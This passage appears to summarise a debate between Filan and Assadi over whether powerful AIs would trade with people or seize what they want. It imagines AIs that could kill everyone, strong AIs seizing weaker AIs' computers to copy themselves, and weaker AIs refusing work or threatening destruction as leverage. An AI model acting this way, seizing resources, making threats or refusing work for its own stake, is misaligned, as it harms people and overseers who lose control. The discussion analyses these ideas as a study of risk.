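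Filan also imagines AIs that will never be obsolete, do 60 per cent of all work and could kill everyone else. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs, fearing for their own property, might refuse to work or demand higher wages. Filan counters that the strongest AIs could seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their computers first. He adds that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the strongest AIs would only have to build small models again. They agree that it is an open question whether computers would remain that easy to destroy. The threat of higher wages also works only on AIs that give enough weight to later costs.

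Filan also objects that people take what they want from animals, and a much more intelligent AI might treat people the same way. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, while people and AIs can talk to each other. The gap in ability between people and AIs also need not prevent trade. A man selling ice cream on a beach may understand little of Amazon's contracts and software, but the company doesn't seize his stall.

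Filan argues that if the fear of being next were strong enough, people who worry about powerful AIs would stop killing pigs to set a better example. Filan has the impression that vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replies that few people have considered how later AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know that stronger ones are coming. Animals also kill each other, so people who kill animals aren't breaking a shared rule against killing. Still, the example counts against Assadi, because even people who expect more powerful minds have mostly not given up a present benefit in the hope of better treatment later.
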